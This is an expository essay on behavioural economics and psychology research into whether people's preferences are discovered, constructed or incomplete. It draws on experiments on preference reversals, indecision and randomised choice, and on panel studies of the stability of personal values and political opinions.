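Practice can still make constructed preferences more consistent. Slovic mentions market experiments that eliminated preference reversals through repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Plott could count these as discovery, but people who lose money each time their answers conflict will learn to make them agree, whether or not they had a preference to begin with. In a later study of preference reversals, Sugden and his co-authors also doubted that repeated markets generally reveal preferences free of anomalies.

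In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson suggest how a constructed preference might last. People decide, they propose, by searching their memories for an option's merits and faults, and whatever they recall first makes the rest harder to recall for a while. A homeowner setting a price thinks first of the house's merits, while a buyer may start with its drawbacks and so arrive at a lower figure from the same facts. Remembering something can also change how easily it comes to mind later, so a person's preference may depend on the order in which she met earlier questions, and two people who started out alike could end up with different preferences.

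*Constructing Stable Preferences* likewise describes preferences that consolidate with experience, so that experienced consumers accept a narrower range of options. It is less clear whether one passing influence can have such a lasting effect. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* describes the results so far as mixed.

Payne and colleagues say that their "building code" for surveys that help people construct a preference must depend on whether the survey's purpose is prediction or design. Suppose a council wants to predict how many people will buy passes to a riverside park. It should survey people under conditions like those in which they will actually decide, including the distractions. If the council is still designing the park, it may prefer to know what people would want after an hour's careful thought, even though few of them will think about it for that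 long.

### Liking things that do not exist yet

Itamar Simonson, a marketing professor who had helped show how context shapes choices, argued in 2008 that researchers had taken the idea that preferences are constructed too far. His main example was a pillow that he was surprised to like so much, since he had been satisfied with how he slept before trying it. The circumstances might explain why he tried the pillow, but he thought he liked it because of a preference he already had.

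He called this an *inherent preference*. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift's *The Synthesis of Preference* quotes his definition, which covers stable dispositions that a person has for a long time, even before any test of them. A person can have such a disposition towards something that doesn't exist yet. Before Nintendo released the Wii, a games console with a motion-sensitive controller, its future customers had no opinion of the controller, but many may already have been disposed to enjoy it.

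Simonson also thought that the famous experiments exaggerated how much people construct their preferences. People find it hard to judge an option in isolation, so they compare it with whatever else is in front of them. Researchers often used unusual tasks that gave participants little else to go on, and then drew sweeping conclusions about preferences. He expected inherent preferences to matter more when people experience a product directly. A shopper reading "medium firmness" on a label may be easy to influence, but after sleeping on the pillow for a week she has better evidence of whether she likes it.

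James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne replied in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They pointed out that theories of construction had never ruled out stable preferences, and they thought researchers would learn more by studying the conditions that produce stability. They found the word "inherent" unclear. They also argued that construction can affect how people experience a product as well as how they predict they will experience it. If a pillow feels softer to someone who believes it was expensive, a week of sleeping on it is not a neutral test of their preference.

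The complaint about "inherent" fits Simonson's own example. Had he disliked the pillow, he could have said that he lacked the disposition. Since he liked it, he says that he had it. Unless someone can identify the disposition before the person tries the thing, it explains any result after the fact.​

Kivetz and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Simonson, admit that it is currently hard to test whether an inherent or a constructed preference produced a particular choice. For example, something in the shop that Simonson never noticed might have created his attraction to the pillow.

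They try to make the idea more precise by treating the dispositions as more general than preferences for specific things. A child who has never eaten chocolate has no preference for it over broccoli, but may have a disposition towards sweet things that produces one at the first bite. Similarly, the Wii's customers may have wanted lifelike games without wanting any particular controller. People can then construct a specific preference on the spot from a disposition they already had.

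Kivetz and colleagues also point out that many demonstrations of constructed preferences work only if people already have some preferences. For example, a shop can make a laptop more tempting by displaying a slower one beside it at the same price, but only to customers who already prefer faster laptops.

To combine the two influences, they point to an equation that Tversky and Simonson had proposed in 1993:

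V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S)

V is how attractive option x is to a person choosing from the set S, v(x) is its value to them regardless of the other options, g(x, S) is what it gains or loses from those options, and θ is the weight on that gain or loss. Suppose a small coffee is worth 6 to a customer and a medium 5, so she buys the small. The café then adds a large, and the medium gains 3 from being the compromise. If θ is 0.5, the medium scores 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 and she switches. If θ is 0.2, it scores 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6 and she stays with the small. Kivetz and colleagues suggest that θ may differ between people, products and settings. If so, the debate over what preferences are would become a question of how much context matters and when.

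The equation does not specify where v(x) comes from. As Kivetz and colleagues acknowledge, a preference can look stable because a person keeps constructing it in the same context. A customer who always sees the same three sizes might choose the medium for years and appear to inherently prefer it.

### Wording and menus as evidence

Someone's answer may also change because her beliefs have changed. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have argued, with colleagues, that the wording of a question and the options on a menu often carry information. Speakers tend to describe a treatment by its death rate when it kills more patients than other treatments do. A patient who is more worried by "20 percent die" than by "80 percent survive" may therefore be reasonably inferring that the treatment is deadlier than the alternatives. Weber and Johnson cite McKenzie's suggestion that "half full"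 and "half empty" convey different things about a glass. Defaults can also carry information, since officials who favour organ donation are more likely to make it the default, and citizens can take the default as a recommendation.

Sher and McKenzie tested the idea with two applicants for a programming job. One had better grades but had written only 10 programs in an unfamiliar language, while the other had written 70. Participants who saw both applicants offered a higher salary to the one with 70 programs, but among participants who saw only one applicant, the one with better grades got higher offers. Researchers would normally call this a preference reversal. But the participants also had very different ideas of how many programs a typical applicant had written, because those who saw a single applicant had only one number to go by. When Sher and McKenzie gave these estimates to new participants,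 each of whom assessed just one applicant, the same reversal appeared.

An employer in this experiment could care about experience just as much throughout and still change her offer, because her idea of what counts as a lot of experience changes. A changed answer therefore does not necessarily mean that she lacked a value. The result also does not show that she had a specific preference beforehand, since she may have worked out the salary only when asked for it.

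This explanation works less well for the casino bets. The gamblers knew all the odds and prizes, so they probably learned nothing about either from being asked for a price. Sher, McKenzie and their colleagues accept that some effects of context have no such rational explanation. They also note that the usual tests of rationality assume complete preferences. Someone with no preference between two options can pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without making a mistake.

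### People with different histories

All of these theories allow answers to grow steadier with experience. They differ more over whether similar people with different early experiences would come to give the same answers after practising on the same options. Either result would need careful interpretation, because people who construct their preferences could converge after seeing the same market price, and people who are discovering theirs could continue to differ because some of them stopped exploring.

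| Theory | What happens as a person gains experience | Whether people with different histories should converge |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered preferences | Practice, feedback and incentives reduce errors, and choices settle on preferences the person already had | Yes, if their underlying tastes are alike and they have all tried the relevant options |
| Constructed preferences | Answers may become consistent as the person settles on a method or remembers earlier answers | Not necessarily: early influences can last, though shared prices or advice can bring people together |
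| Inherent preferences | Trying the thing brings out a disposition, and context matters less | Yes, once they have experienced the thing, if their dispositions are alike |
| Information account | The person learns what is typical, so wording and menus tell her less | Their beliefs should converge if they end up with the same evidence, but their choices can differ if their values do |

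## How firm values can leave specific preferences open

A woman can be sure that she cares about otters and about swimming, and know roughly how much she values one relative to the other, yet have no preference between two plans for cleaning up a river. Firm values can be too imprecise to rank every pair of options, so she may have no preference even after careful thought. Simple arithmetic shows which pairs her values leave unranked.

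### Utility without completeness

Economists write p ≽ q when a person finds p at least as good as q. Her preferences are complete if p ≽ q or q ≽ p for any two options. She is indifferent when both are true and has a gap when neither is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave modern utility theory its axioms, assumed completeness. But *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) quotes a passage in which they conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither say which option they prefer nor call the two equally desirable.

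In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) built a parallel theory without that assumption. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. Like other axioms, it is inaccurate as a description of real life, but he found it hard to accept even as an ideal. He asked whether it is rational to force people to make decisions that are highly hypothetical or too complex for intuition.

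Later theorists described a person with gaps by a set of utility functions, U, in place of a single one:

p ≽ q if and only if u(p) ≥ u(q) for every u in U

Each function u scores every option, and U contains all such functions that are compatible with the person's values. She prefers p to q only if every function in U scores p at least as high as q and at least one scores it higher. If U contains only one function, she can compare any two options. For gambles, u(p) is the average utility of the prizes, weighted by their chances. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that such a set exists, and is unique in a well-defined sense, if a person's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness and the prizes meet a technical condition.

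Truman Bewley's theory treats uncertainty about facts in much the same way. A person has one utility function but several estimates of the odds, and she ranks one bet above another only if it has higher expected utility under every estimate.

### Three plans for a river

Suppose a council gives each plan for the river a score for wildlife, a, and a score for swimming, b. The woman values a plan at

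wa + (1 − w)b

where w is the weight she puts on wildlife. Her values fix w only between 0.4 and 0.7, so U contains one scoring rule for every weight in that range.

| Comparison | Range of w | Difference in value | At the lowest w | At the highest w | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 3) against (4, 4) | 0.4 to 0.7 | 5w − 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | Prefers (8, 3) |
| (8, 3) against (4, 6) | 0.4 to 0.7 | 7w − 3 | −0.2 | 1.9 | Gap |
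| (8.1, 3) against (4, 6) | 0.4 to 0.7 | 7.1w − 3 | −0.16 | 1.97 | Gap |
| (8, 3) against (4, 6) | 0.5 to 0.6 | 7w − 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Prefers (8, 3) |

She has never settled on an exact weight w, but she prefers (8, 3) to (4, 4) because (4, 4) would score higher only if w were below 0.2, which is outside her range. The plans (8, 3) and (4, 6) score equally when w is 3/7, or about 0.43. That is inside her range, so some of the weights she accepts favour (8, 3) and others favour (4, 6).

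If she were indifferent between (8, 3) and (4, 6), any improvement to (8, 3) would make her prefer it. Raising its wildlife score to 8.1 makes it better than before at every weight, but she still has no preference between it and (4, 6). The score would have to reach 8.5 before she preferred it.

Experience of rivers could perhaps narrow w to between 0.5 and 0.6, and she would then prefer (8, 3). If w narrowed to between 0.40 and 0.42 instead, she would prefer (4, 6). Her present values don't determine which preference she will form.

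Defenders of completeness argue that gaps in a person's preferences can lead her to accept a worse plan. Suppose the woman has (8.1, 3) and the council offers her (4, 6) instead. She has no preference, so she may accept. The council then offers (8, 3) for (4, 6), and she may accept again. After two swaps that she had no reason to refuse, she has a plan that is worse than her original one at every weight. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up and refusing anything worse than that. But her choice between (8, 3) and (4, 6) then depends on what she had before, which a person with complete preferences would never need to consider.

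If a researcher insists on an answer, she has to use some weight. After a question about otters, she might use 0.6 and choose (8, 3). After a question about swimming, she might use 0.41 and choose (4, 6). Her values have not changed, and she would choose (8, 3) over (4, 4) after either question. So if gaps explain why wording affects answers, wording should matter mostly in comparisons that people find hard.

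### Agreement on seriousness without a price

The same reasoning fits the 1979 experiment on causes of death, in which two groups agreed on relative seriousness but gave answers that implied dollar values differing by a factor of about 100. In Gregory and colleagues' account, both groups put deaths from smoking and alcohol at the low end and deaths from pesticides and nuclear accidents at the top.

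Let s be the seriousness of a death from a given cause, and k the number of dollars that one unit of seriousness is worth. The loss from that death is k × s. When people compare two deaths, k cancels out, so they can rank all 34 causes without settling on a value for k. They need k to compare a death with a sum of money. If k could be anything from $10,000 to $1,000,000, the loss from an alcohol death could be about $9,000 to $900,000, and people would have no preference about whether to pay a sum between those limits to prevent one. But the two ends of that range come from different groups, so the experiment did not measure the width of any one person's range.

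People who lack such an exchange rate may refuse to name a price. In one study that Gregory and colleagues cite, 35 percent of respondents valued cleaner air highly on other scales but either would not say what they would pay for it or said zero. Some of them may have thought that polluters should pay, in which case their answers would reflect a firm preference about who pays rather than a missing preference.

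Gregory and colleagues also think the missing exchange rate is one of the main reasons people offer almost as much to clean up a few lakes as to clean up all of them. Kahneman and Knetsch proposed instead that people are paying for moral satisfaction and get nearly as much of it from the smaller cause. The two explanations are compatible, because someone with no price in mind for a lake could well offer what feels like a decent gift.

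### Letting people say they don't know

Gaps in people's preferences are hard to detect in an ordinary experiment, because participants have to choose even when they have no preference. Nielsen and Rigotti recruited 639 people online to compare gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else, while another paid $11 and $9. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say that they didn't know how they ranked them.

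To give participants a reason to answer honestly, Nielsen and Rigotti also told them that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and then pick a gamble for them from a pair they had not seen. The algorithm would ignore any question they answered with "I don't know".

Thirty-nine percent of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so in only about 3 percent of comparisons. Even the most undecided person had an answer for 33 of the 50 comparisons. Participants seemed to distinguish not knowing from ranking two options equally. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93 percent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know.

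They also tended to say they didn't know which gamble they preferred when the two were very different, and to report ties when the two were more similar. The river example suggests why. If a plan loses one point for swimming, the woman will be undecided when it gains between about 0.4 and 1.5 points for wildlife. If it loses three points, she will be undecided when it gains between about 1.3 and 4.5. The same uncertainty about w leaves her undecided over a wider range when the gains and losses are larger.

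Uncertainty about how often the word of the day is a verb may explain some of the participants' indecision, since almost half said they were uncertain of their estimate. But when Nielsen and Rigotti gave new participants exact odds, 37 percent still said at least once that they didn't know. For these simple gambles, most of the difficulty seems to have been in deciding how much risk they wanted to take.

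The figure rose to 76 percent in another group of 200, for whom the experimenters hid some payoffs or wrote them as deliberately awkward algebra. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign that gaps are more common in complicated choices. But it is poor evidence about values, because someone who can't tell which gamble pays more may still be sure that she wants more money.

The original participants also went through the same comparisons without the option of a tie or "I don't know". When they had to choose, they picked the other gamble in 14 percent of the comparisons where they had stated a clear preference when free to decline. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals may reveal gaps that people are unaware of. If reversals count as gaps, 98 percent of participants had at least one gap. That figure is weak evidence, because a person with complete preferences who accidentally picked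 the wrong gamble one time in twenty would have about a 90 percent chance of at least one reversal in 45 comparisons.

The comparisons in which some participants said they didn't know were largely the ones in which others reversed themselves, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 in the two sets of questions. This is what we would expect if gaps in people's preferences explain why their answers change. But accidental reversals would also be more common when two gambles are nearly equal in value, and people might call those comparisons hard too.

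Forcing people to choose made their answers somewhat less coherent. About 4.0 percent of forced choices were circular, as when someone ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. The figure was 1.7 percent for strict preferences that people gave freely, or 3.3 percent counting circles that involved ties. Nielsen and Rigotti think forced choices still approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple experiments like theirs, because gaps in people's preferences were rare.

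In another experiment, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues asked people to choose between headsets and let some of them pay a small fee to postpone a choice until the end. About 35 percent did so at least once, and choices were more consistent when people had this option. Postponing doesn't prove there is a gap in someone's preferences, because she may just want time to find out which headset she already prefers.

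How many people admit to being undecided depends a good deal on what happens when they do. In experiments from the 1980s by Michèle Cohen and her colleagues, the experimenter chose for participants who answered "I do not know," and about 10 percent showed indecision. In a 2015 study by Cubitt and others, 87 percent said they were unsure somewhere on a list of choices, but they had to state a definite switching point anyway, so admitting doubt had no consequences for them.

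Ties can mislead researchers too. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) imagines a community choosing between planting trees and building a playground. One resident prefers the trees and two are indifferent. If each must name one option and the two indifferent residents happen to name the playground, it wins even though nobody prefers it. The same could happen if those two residents had gaps instead of ties.

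Gerasimou looked for ties in people's preferences by letting 138 people at a Scottish university choose as many pairs of gift cards as they liked from each of 50 menus. Anyone who chose a whole menu got one of its pairs at random, so picking everything was risky for someone who had a favourite. The choices of 100 participants came close to those of a person with complete preferences, and 83 percent of those 100 had at least one tie, meaning they liked two pairs equally. The incentives work as intended for people with complete preferences, but a participant who couldn't compare two pairs might also choose both, and would then look indifferent.

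*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes a related complaint about surveys on moral choices. One such question asked whether a kidney should go to a patient who would live 10 more years and has one dependent or to a patient who would live 20 more years and has none. The paper cites growing evidence that people hesitate over such questions, contradict themselves or express anguish. A researcher who records only the final choice gives it the same weight as a decisive judgment.

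### Choosing to toss a coin

Many people would rather leave a hard choice to chance. Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, gave participants lists in which one option stayed the same and the other varied, and let them randomise between the two options in any row. Most participants randomised in most questions and over wide ranges. In a 2021 version of the paper, people comparing a sure sum with an even chance of $20 or nothing typically randomised for every sum from $5.30 to $12.

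A person whose preferences have a gap might toss a coin to choose, but so might someone who is indifferent or who likes to hedge. Suppose a woman has no idea whether a ball in an urn is red or black. If she tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, she has an even chance of winning whatever colour the ball is. She may prefer this to simply betting on red or on black, even if her preferences have no gaps.

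Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, looked for gaps with bets of this kind. Participants compared a bet on an urn with an unknown mixture of colours to lotteries with known odds, and could randomise between the two. The experiment also measured how much they would pay to be able to randomise. Someone who strictly prefers to hedge should pay at least a little, so Cettolin and Riedl treated randomising but being unwilling to pay for it as a sign of a gap. According to the published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half the participants behaved as a variant of Bewley's theory predicts, and mistakes did not explain the pattern.

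*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) separated the motives in more detail. In each of 12 rounds, 218 participants saw two shapes and could bet on which was larger, or randomise between the two bets. For each bet, they also stated the chance of winning that would make an ordinary lottery equally good, and could give a range, such as 45 to 55 percent, if they had no single figure. Halevy and colleagues worked out which combinations of answers someone with complete preferences could give, even if she likes to hedge.

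Participants randomised in 63 percent of rounds. In 32 percent of those rounds, they valued both bets at exactly 50 percent, which is consistent with indifference. Hedging could explain another 38 percent. The remaining 30 percent fitted neither explanation, and Halevy and colleagues attribute them to gaps in participants' preferences. They consider this a minimum, because people with gaps can also give answers that happen to look complete.

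The experiment's most telling comparison is between a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles. The pairs were about equally hard to judge, and participants picked the larger shape 58 percent of the time for the squares and 55 percent for the rectangles. But they valued both bets at exactly 50 percent half the time for the squares, and only 18 percent of the time for the rectangles. For the rectangles, they more often gave ranges, and more of their answers were incompatible with complete preferences. A square has only one length to judge, whereas a rectangle may be taller but narrower than its neighbour, much as a river plan may be better for otters but worse for swimmers. However, everyone wanted to bet on the larger shape, so the gaps in their preferences came from their beliefs about size, and the experiment doesn't show how often people lack a preference because their values conflict.

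Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, is more sceptical about gaps. He had 900 people mix pairs of lotteries in any proportions, then mix one of the original lotteries with the mixture they had made. Suppose a woman gave 70 percent of the weight to lottery A and 30 percent to lottery B. If she thought this was the best mixture, she should give it all the weight in the second round. If 70 percent only meant that she leaned towards A, she should lean towards A again. Between 75 and 80 percent of the mixtures fitted this kind of leaning, and fewer than 15 percent fitted a real preference for mixtures.

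Participants could also skip a question and accept a substitute lottery that they had not seen. They skipped 10 to 15 percent of the questions in the first part, and Adeney concludes that uncertainty about preferences contributed little. But participants can lack a preference without skipping, because someone who can't rank A and B has no particular reason to give up both for a lottery she knows nothing about.

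Adeney's favoured explanation is also closer to the theory of gaps than it sounds. In one version of it, random utility theory, a person again has a set of utility functions, but chance picks one of them each time she chooses. If every weight between 0.4 and 0.7 is equally likely to come to the woman's mind, she will choose the river plan (8, 3) over (4, 6) about 90 percent of the time. A researcher who saw only her choices would probably conclude that she preferred (8, 3) and occasionally made a mistake. On the theory of gaps, she has no preference between the two plans, and the 90 percent reflects which weights tend to come to mind.

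### A preference that is hard to work out

It is also possible that people nearly always have a preference but can't see it clearly. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, suppose that there is a best decision for each person, given her own tastes, and that she can work it out only roughly. They call her doubt about whether she has found it cognitive uncertainty. Her average answer in their model is

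E[a°] = λa* + (1 − λ)d

Here a* is the best decision, a° is the one a person makes, and d is the answer she would give without thinking, which they assume is somewhere in the middle. The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and falls as the problem gets harder. Suppose that on perfect reflection a woman would value a 90 percent chance of $20 at $18 and a 10 percent chance of $20 at $2. If d is $10 and λ is 0.8, she will on average say $16.40 and $3.60. She appears to avoid risk in the first gamble and seek it in the second, although on perfect reflection she would value each at its average payoff.

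To measure this uncertainty, Enke and Graeber asked people to value a gamble, then asked how certain they were that they "actually" valued it within 50 cents of the figure they gave. People reported some uncertainty in more than 80 percent of decisions. The less certain they were, the less their valuations responded to the odds, as the model predicts. When people reported no uncertainty, the typical valuation showed almost none of the usual distortion. Making the problems more complicated increased both the uncertainty and the distortion.

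These results make it plausible that much apparent inconsistency comes from the difficulty of working out an answer. But they can't show that people already had an answer to find, because asking people how certain they are of their answer presupposes that one exists. Someone with no existing value for the gamble would also have to report low certainty. Enke and Graeber say that possible sources of doubt include not knowing one's preferences and having trouble combining the odds and the prizes, and that their measure can't separate these sources.

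The difference matters to a researcher who has time to ask more questions. If the woman has a hidden preference between the river plans, simplifying the question should bring her answers closer to it, whichever simplification he uses. If she has a gap instead of a preference, the average of her answers to ten questions will depend on how often he mentioned the otters.

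## Asking the same people again

If people have a few firm values and work out most of their other preferences when asked, they should give steadier answers about what matters to them in general than about a particular river, policy or piece of writing. Researchers can check this with panel studies, in which they ask the same people the same questions months or years apart.

### General values

Most panel studies of values use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (not the Schwarz who wrote about survey questions). He defines values as broad goals that guide how people live. *Research on value development in the school context* lists ten of them: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with similar values next to each other and conflicting values opposite. For example,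 benevolence and universalism, which both involve caring about others, are opposite power and achievement, which involve control and success for oneself.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, measured nine of these values in 1,599 Dutch people seven times between 2008 and 2020. They checked whether the people who cared most about each value in one wave still did in another. A correlation of 1 would mean everyone kept the same place in the order, and 0 would mean the earlier order did not predict the later one. The average correlation was 0.53 between neighbouring waves, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the whole 12 years.

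The correlation of 0.53 between neighbouring waves hardly depended on the time between them. It averaged 0.54 for waves one year apart and 0.53 for waves three years apart. If people's values had drifted steadily, with each of the six intervals multiplying the correlation by 0.53, the 12-year correlation would have been about 0.02 rather than 0.44. Most of the change between neighbouring waves must therefore have been temporary. Some people may have been in an odd mood, for instance, or ticked the boxes in a hurry. If this temporary variation was about equally large in each wave, and lasting change between neighbouring waves was small, the lasting part of people's values had a 12-year correlation of roughly 0.44 ÷ 0.53, or 0.83.

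Other panels show higher initial correlations. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed 270 people aged 20 to 28 at the start and found average correlations of 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. *Measuring the four higher order values in Schwartz's theory* reports correlations of 0.65 to 0.69 after one year for four broad groups of values. Questionnaires that combine several questions into each score average out some of the noise, which may explain part of the difference.

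Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The correlation averaged 0.61, but it was above 0.84 for a quarter of people and below 0.47 for another quarter. The average was lowest among Millennials, the youngest generation in the study. Part of the agreement comes from people ranking the values similarly. On average, they ranked benevolence highest and stimulation lowest, so one person's 2008 ranking would probably resemble a stranger's 2020 ranking.

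Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, followed 2,875 Australian adults for two years and found that the more important a value was to people, the more stable it tended to be. Values also seem to be more stable when they fit together. *Value incoherence precedes value change*, which covers 7,126 children and adolescents, found that those whose values fit the usual circular pattern less closely later changed more. But according to *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, the evidence on adults is scarce and largely inconclusive because few studies have followed people for long.

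### Values without reasons

A value can last for years because nobody questions it. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire studied what he called cultural truisms, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth every day. In the Opinion Science interview *Values with Greg Maio*, Maio, also a psychologist, recalls McGuire's finding that people agreed strongly with the truisms but often couldn't say why, and that a paragraph or two of arguments against tooth-brushing quickly changed their minds.

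Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, suspected that people hold values such as equality and helpfulness as truisms, with little reasoning to support them. In their first experiment, people who analysed their reasons for particular values then changed their ratings of how important those values were. In the second, people changed their ratings only if they had not received supporting reasons beforehand. This suggests that the ratings changed because people looked for support and found little, rather than because of thinking alone.

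A direct attack on a value can change people's ratings more. Maio wrote roughly two pages of arguments against equality, expecting people to be too attached to it to care. He recalled their ratings moving by roughly 30 to 50 percent, though he couldn't remember the exact figures. *The vulnerability of values to attack* (2003) reports a later experiment of the same kind, in which people who had first worked out their own defence of equality were less persuaded by the attack.

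These results are compatible with the Dutch panel, because people rarely have to defend equality against a two-page argument in an ordinary year. The results also don't show whether the changes in ratings lasted. Many of the changes in the Dutch panel were temporary, and these may have been too.

They also don't show that people had no value to report. A woman who cares about equality may be bad at explaining why, just as someone can recognise a face easily and still describe it badly. Maio and Olson's third experiment gives some support to this. Among people who readily adjust their behaviour to the situation, ratings made after analysing reasons predicted related attitudes less well than ratings made before, so for those people, at least, the unexamined answer was the better report. A researcher who asks the woman at the café to explain why she cares about nature before asking what the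 river is worth to her may therefore change the value he wants her to start from.

### Values that people say they would never trade

Some people say that no benefit could justify cutting down an ancient forest. The psychologist Jonathan Baron calls this a *protected value*, one that a person refuses to trade for anything else, however large the gain. In the example of the river plans, a woman with a protected value for wildlife would put a weight of 1 on it, so no improvement in swimming could make up for the loss of a single otter.

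In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested how absolute these statements are. They suspected that people make them without thinking of exceptions, the way they might agree that all apples are red. In the first of seven experiments, Leshner read 50 students a list of 13 actions and asked whether each could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. The students answered "never" 57 percent of the time, and 90 percent of them gave that answer about a company dumping its trash in a local river. Leshner then suggested that some of these values might not really be protected, and asked the students to think of benefits that would make the actions acceptable.

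The students could describe an exception for 53 percent of the protected values, but they gave up only 10 percent of them. Many described an exception and then repeated that there were none. In a later experiment, people had to find exceptions to some values but not to others. The share they protected fell from 48 to 34 percent for the values they had to find exceptions to and stayed level for the rest (46 and 47 percent). In another experiment, the overall fall from 57 to 54 percent was too small to rule out chance, partly because some people became stricter about actions that nobody had asked them to reconsider.

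Some of those who gave way may have been trying to please the researchers, whose instructions made it fairly clear that exceptions were welcome. A later test avoids this problem by never asking people to reconsider. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine being regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Some said that any chance of a particular harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant, was unacceptable. Yet when the benefit was certain and the chance of that harm was 1 in 10 million, these people approved the wheat 43 percent of the time. When the chance was 1 in 10, they approved it 7.5 percent of the time.

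Participants may have treated a chance of 1 in 10 million as zero, so the last experiment also varied the amount of harm, from one incident to 125. The amount affected their decisions about as much whether or not they had called the value protected, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that even one incident is too many.

Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That seems right about the refusal to trade, which people often abandon when the loss is small enough, but it would be misleading about the value itself. A woman who lowers the weight she puts on wildlife from 1 to 0.95 may still turn down nearly every plan that harms an otter.

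### Opinions and coin tosses

Unlike Maio, Olson, Baron and Leshner, who all intervened between people's first and second answers, the political scientist Philip Converse studied how answers changed without an intervention. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their party loyalty was fairly steady, with a correlation above 0.7 over two years. For most policy questions, the correlation was between about 0.3 and 0.5.

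One question was whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. The answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 about as well as they predicted those from 1958. Converse reasoned that if people had been changing their minds, more of them would have moved away from their first answers by 1960 than by 1958. He concluded that a minority had a fixed opinion about housing and power, and that everyone else answered as if by tossing a coin. Researchers call these random answers *non-attitudes*.

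Suppose 100 people answer a yes/no question that divides them evenly. Forty have fixed views, and the other 60 answer by tossing a coin. When they are asked again, the 40 repeat their answers, and so do about 30 of the 60, by chance. Seventy percent of people have given the same answer twice, although only 40 percent have an opinion. On an evenly split question, the correlation between the first and second answers is twice the share of people who repeat their answer, minus 1, so here it is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. It will still be 0.4 after twenty years, because the people with fixed views keep them and the rest keep tossing coins.

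Christopher Achen gave the best-known reply in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He argued that people with stable opinions could still give unstable answers if the questions were vague. Someone who wants the government to build houses but not power stations has no good way to answer a question about both. When Achen corrected the same interviews for measurement error, he found that people's opinions were very stable. He also found that education and interest in politics had little to do with how erratic people's answers were, and he attributed the instability to the questions.

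Achen's explanation fits the invented example as well as Converse's does. If all 100 people have fixed views, but each gives the wrong answer about 18 percent of the time, 70 percent will still give the same answer both times.

| What people are doing | Correlation, first and second interview | Correlation, first and fourth interview | Same answer in three interviews | Same answer in four interviews |
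|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% have fixed views and the rest toss a coin | 0.40 | 0.40 | 55% | 47.5% |
| Everyone has a fixed view but answers wrongly 18% of the time | 0.40 | 0.40 | 55% | 44.5% |
| Everyone has a view, with a 30% chance of changing it between interviews | 0.40 | 0.06 | 49% | 34% |

Repeated interviews easily identify people who are really changing their minds, but they are much worse at telling coin-tossing from error. In this example, the two produce identical results in the first three interviews and differ by only three percentage points in the fourth. Achen's correction can't separate them either, because it counts everything temporary as error, including any coin tosses. The figure of 0.83 for Dutch values has the same limitation, since it describes only what lasted.

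John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a third account in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They thought most people have considerations both for and against a policy, and answer from whichever come to mind. Suppose a woman has eight considerations in favour of cleaning up the river and two against, and each time she answers from one picked at random. She will say yes 80 percent of the time. Her answers will look almost exactly like those of someone in Achen's model who supports the cleanup and makes a mistake 18 percent of the time. However, when she says no, she is expressing a consideration she holds rather than making a mistake.

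Since the answers alone can't distinguish these accounts, Zaller and Feldman also asked people what had gone through their minds as they answered. People who mentioned considerations on both sides were more likely to change their answers later. This is hard to explain if vague questions cause all the instability, and it also counts against the idea that people have no reasons for their unstable answers. A woman torn between otters and taxes may answer as unpredictably as a coin toss and still have reasons for both answers.

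In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey examined 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of Americans three times, two years apart. Someone who opposes a policy in the first interview and supports it in the second may have changed her mind, or her answers may merely vary around a settled disposition. The second answer should predict the third better than the first does if she has changed her mind, but both should predict it equally well if her disposition is settled. For most questions, the results were closer to the pattern expected from settled dispositions. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile issues.

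A person can have a settled disposition without having a settled preference. Someone who has been evenly torn about a policy since she was twenty has a very stable disposition, but it doesn't give her an answer to a yes/no question. So Kiley and Vaisey's results are good evidence that most people seldom change their views for long, but little evidence of how many people had a view on each question.

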